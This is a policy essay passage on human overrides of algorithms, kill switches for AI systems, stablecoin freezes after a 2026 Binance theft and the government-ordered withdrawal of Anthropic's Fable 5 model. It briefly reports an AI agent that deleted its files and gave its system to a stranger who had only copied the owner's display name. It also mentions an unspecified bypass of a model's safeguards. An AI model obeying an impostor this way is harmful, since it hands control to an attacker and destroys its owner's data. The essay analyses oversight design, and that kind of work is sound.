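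People can also apply overrides unequally. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, judges using another tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But following the Virginia tool strictly would have led to longer sentences for young people, which the judges partly prevented by departing from it.

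### Managers who hire against the test

Employers have a simpler goal than courts, but their managers' overrides had similar results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant, and compared 445 managers' exceptions with how long their 91,000 hires stayed.

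Retention mattered to the companies because they paid for weeks of training, and half the workers who left did so within 99 days. Workers whose manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed 6–7% less time, or about six days less for someone who would otherwise have stayed 99 days.

The managers might have had good reasons that the data didn't capture. For example, the researchers couldn't see job offers, so managers may have chosen yellow applicants only after green ones declined. But managers hired some of the better-rated applicants they had passed over in a later month, and the green ones among them stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants also appeared to stay longer than yellow ones hired first, but that estimate was too imprecise to settle much. The researchers didn't find that managers who made more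 exceptions hired more productive workers, though they had output figures for only about a quarter of hires.

The companies didn't assign discretion at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be. It still undermines the common assumption that someone who overrules a machine must have information the machine lacks.

### People who don't step in

People also defer to machines or leave a problem alone when they should act. Perez cites a study of airline pilots, who must abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but did so only about 3% of the time. In his own study of AI incidents, the system kept running in 972 cases, and in 340 of those someone could have stopped it but didn't.

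A machine's advice also changes what people are willing to do. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change how much a judge risks by making a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it, but one who overrode it is left with the blame.

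It can be hard to tell whether people are really checking a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges who received one risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. That figure could come from judges who follow good advice and reject bad advice, or from judges who defer too much in some cases and too little in others. In a laboratory experiment that the review describes, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone.

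Courts have accepted risk scores partly because a human makes the final decision. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), notes that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing on the ground that judges kept their discretion. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and, according to Perez's summary, concluded that they make governments' use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform.

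The person assigned to check a machine may also be blamed when the check fails. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons human oversight can fail, including too little time to react, a confusing screen, tiredness and a lack of courage. Several of these are the designer's fault. A clerk who has ten seconds to approve each payment will miss mistakes, but her employer can still say that a human approved every payment.

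There is also some evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes showed staff the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information from callers that the software lacked, and more time than a bail judge has in a five-minute hearing.

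### Routine decisions and rare emergencies

The studies of judges and managers measured how well people replaced a machine's routine predictions with their own. Deciding on an emergency stop instead requires noticing that the machine has broken down or is doing serious harm. A judge who is bad at predicting arrests might still notice that the software has given every defendant the highest score because somebody loaded the wrong file. The escrow developer doesn't have to be good at judging sellers to see that her program pays them for parcels that never arrive.

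Emergencies are hard to recognize because they are rare. Suppose a payment program breaks down on one day in 1,000. Its operator spots 90% of breakdowns but wrongly suspects one on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, she will on average stop the program about ten times when nothing is wrong and 0.9 times for a real breakdown, so more than nine in ten of her stops will be mistakes.

She may still be right to stop it every time. If a mistaken stop costs $20,000 in delays and a timely one saves $5 million, her ten mistakes cost $200,000, while catching the one real fault saves $4.5 million on average. A stop button can therefore be worth having even if most overrides are mistakes. But if each mistaken stop cost $500,000, ten of them would cost more than she could expect to save, so it matters whether a machine can stop cheaply and restart quickly. These figures also leave out the risk that repeated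 false alarms could teach her colleagues to ignore her.

### Stop mechanisms as targets

The judges and managers in those studies were trying to do their jobs. Other people may use the power to stop a machine for their own purposes. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave control of its system to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to put the plant in a safe state in an emergency. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

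Both cases support checking who is giving an order, and the AI agent shouldn't do the checking itself. But a check strict enough to stop every impostor may also prevent the only person in the room from intervening. A connected oven should have a switch that a child can use when the oven overheats, but an instruction to delete a company's files should require stronger proof of identity than a familiar name.

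### Freezing money without a judge

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in twenty minutes on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Some of the money was in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for one dollar each. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address from moving their tokens. According to *Crypto*, a blog post by the economist Santi (2026), Tether made its first big freeze 37 minutes after the thieves received the money, and Circle followed within minutes. Together with smaller issuers, they froze about $3 billion.

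No court could have acted that quickly. The thieves gave up as much as a quarter of the value of their remaining stablecoins in their hurry to exchange them for ether. Santi says that nobody can freeze ether. That is true of companies, but Ethereum's users moved stolen ether after the theft from The DAO by agreeing on a fork.

However, the issuers alone decide how long a freeze lasts, and they gain from a long one. They invest the dollars behind each token, mostly in US government debt, and keep the interest. At a yield of 4%, $3 billion in frozen tokens earns them more than $300,000 a day. Santi cites a finding by the analytics firm BlockSec that Tether had unfrozen only 3.6% of the addresses it froze in 2025. That doesn't show the other freezes were wrong, because thieves' addresses should stay frozen. But because the issuer also decides the appeals, outsiders can't tell how many of the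 frozen addresses belong to innocent owners.

Two lawsuits in New York may provide some evidence of what can go wrong. Conduit, a payments company, says that Tether has frozen $2.76 million of its money since September 2025 and that Tether referred the company to the Brazilian police, who had never targeted its address. Two Thai businessmen are challenging a freeze of $42.4 million that they say began before any court had issued a warrant. Tether disputes both claims, and no judge had ruled on either by early November. The plaintiffs also want the interest Tether earned while it held their money. That seems reasonable if they are innocent, and making issuers give up the interest on every frozen token would remove a reason to delay returning the money.

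### The $6.5 billion order

Binance replaced its customers' losses from its own funds and went to court to recover the money. By 19 November, the courts of Abu Dhabi's international financial center had ordered a freeze on up to $6.5 billion of the alleged thieves' assets. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that the thieves remain unidentified, so the court allowed Binance to serve the order on them through blockchain networks. Exchanges and issuers will receive a continually updated list, then at 26,000 addresses, of wallets holding stolen assets.

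A judge had considered Binance's evidence, which is an important advantage over a freeze that an issuer orders by itself. But unidentified thieves are unlikely to come to court to argue their side, and a list that grows as money moves will sometimes include people who did nothing wrong. The court also made orders against named people who hold some of the stolen assets but whom Binance doesn't accuse of wrongdoing. Suppose Ana sells her car to a stranger who pays her in stablecoins from the theft. Binance may have a good claim to the tokens, but Ana has lost her car and needs a quick way to be heard.

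English courts normally require a company that asks for a freezing order to promise to pay for losses the order causes if the court later decides it should not have been made. This gives the company a reason to be careful and gives an innocent person some hope of compensation. Tether's customers have no such promise when Tether freezes their tokens without going to court.

The Abu Dhabi order also can't freeze bitcoin by itself, because bitcoin has no issuer and no company or official can block an address on its blockchain. A court can forbid a thief to spend stolen bitcoin, but it relies on someone obeying, usually an exchange where the thief tries to turn it into ordinary money. Law360's *DeFi Accountability Issues Exposed By Binance Hack* reports lawyers' concerns that decentralized finance helps attackers move assets beyond the reach of freezing powers. Still, in the week before Binance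 announced its order, the FBI seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, about a fifth of the total.

These limits on freezing bitcoin protect thieves, but they also protect honest owners from mistaken freezes. Someone who worries most about wrongful freezes might therefore prefer bitcoin to a stablecoin, as long as they accept that nobody may be able to help if a thief gets their key.

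### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The withdrawal of two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026 raised similar concerns about government power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, including those it employed, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

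The government said national security required the suspension because someone had demonstrated a way around the model's safeguards. It never published the order, its legal basis or any specific finding about the danger. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

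Anthropic's later disclosure of Mythos 5's break-ins showed that the government had reason to worry about the models' abilities. But the break-ins happened in tests run without the public model's safeguards, so they don't show that the bypass made Fable 5 too dangerous to leave available. The government may also have had good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a way around the safeguards would teach people to use it. It could still have shown the evidence to a judge in private and told the public what kind of harm it feared.

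The order was also a poor fit for the danger. An American could use the bypass as easily as a foreigner, and some of the foreign employees the order excluded might have helped to fix the bypass. In practice the order stopped everyone, but only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. It also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computer systems.

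The process for restoring the models was much better because it depended on evidence of a fix. The government checked the filter that Anthropic had trained to block the bypass, and access then returned in stages until 1 July. But no law required that evidence, and the next company to receive such an order might not know what it has to prove.

### Rules for a stop

Perez proposes rules that deal with many of these problems. He would let the agency overseeing an AI system order the companies that run its infrastructure to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting the system and who can certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Anyone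 affected could get a prompt review.

Under these rules, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 within hours. But it would have had to explain why barring foreigners addressed the danger, and Anthropic would have known what to fix. The rules would also work well for stablecoins. An issuer could freeze suspected stolen funds at once, then have to release them after, say, seven days unless a court extended the freeze. Conduit would then have had a hearing in 2025.

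Setting an override to expire automatically is also risky. If a court is slow, a thief could regain stolen money when a seven-day freeze ends, or a dangerous program could restart because nobody filed to extend the order that stopped it. A judge could grant a brief extension while considering the evidence, but an agency that can renew its own order may do so indefinitely. Requiring new evidence for each renewal helps only if someone outside the agency checks it.

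Perez's standard for acting, serious and imminent harm, suits an attack that spreads in minutes. It suits Robodebt less well, because each false debt did limited damage and the scheme ran for years. With harm of that kind, an ordinary court or an independent auditor has time to order a stop based on a pattern of errors. The evidence needed should depend on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. One credible warning may justify holding a payment for an hour, but shutting down a hospital's computer system for a week should require much stronger evidence.

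It also matters who provides that evidence. The developer usually knows the most about an AI system and has the most to lose if it stops, while the agency may lack the expertise to question the developer's claims. Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest findings. He also wants companies that use high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators and the provider at the same time. European law now has them tell the provider first. The Australian Ombudsman's review of Robodebt relied partly on false answers from an official, which shows the danger of letting a system restart based on its operator's assurances alone.

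The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, contains some of these protections. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would remain in force during the reconsideration, which makes sense in an emergency. But the bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting, so a company could get a quick review and still not know what it must do to restart its system.

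Perez says less about who should pay for a wrongful stop. If the person who stops a system has to pay, she may hesitate, and operators of smart contracts are already slow to use their emergency pauses. But if nobody pays, officials and companies have little reason to avoid careless stops. A sensible compromise would protect an employee who acts in good faith and make her organization compensate the people harmed by the stop. When a government stops a product to protect the public and turns out to be wrong, the public should bear at least some of the cost.

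### Pausing a program or rewriting its results

Many of these risks are smaller if the person in charge can only pause a system. Suppose the escrow developer's key lets her delay payments but not redirect them. A thief who steals the key can delay ninety-nine payments of 10 ether each, but he could take all 990 ether if it also let him change who gets paid. The limit also reduces the harm the developer can do if she is dishonest or an official pressures her.

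Pausing the system also requires less judgment from the developer. Chiodo and colleagues point out that people may be able to recognize a machine's error without being able to do its job. The developer can see that something is wrong with Ben's payments without working out what he owes each customer. The bail judges and hiring managers had a harder task because they replaced the machine's choices with their own. Their poor results are a stronger argument against letting people rewrite a machine's decisions than against letting them pause it.

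There is, however, a good argument for giving people more power. Chiodo and colleagues think that someone who can only let a machine continue or halt it is especially likely to become tired, passive or afraid to act. They see more potential for safety in systems where the person and the machine make decisions together, because the person can see more of what the machine is doing. That may well be right for a doctor planning a patient's treatment with an AI system. It is less attractive for a program holding strangers' money, because the operator could abuse any extra power.

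Pausing the system doesn't return the money Ana has already lost. Someone must be able to correct results, but a different person can do that, and more slowly. The developer could stop the payments on Monday and let a court or an arbitrator hear from Ana and Ben before deciding who gets the money.

Even a narrow pause can have the same effect as a decision if it lasts long enough. A defendant whose bail hearing is on hold stays in jail, and a family whose savings are frozen may not be able to pay the rent. By November 2026 Conduit said it had waited more than a year for its money, although no court had found that it had done anything wrong.
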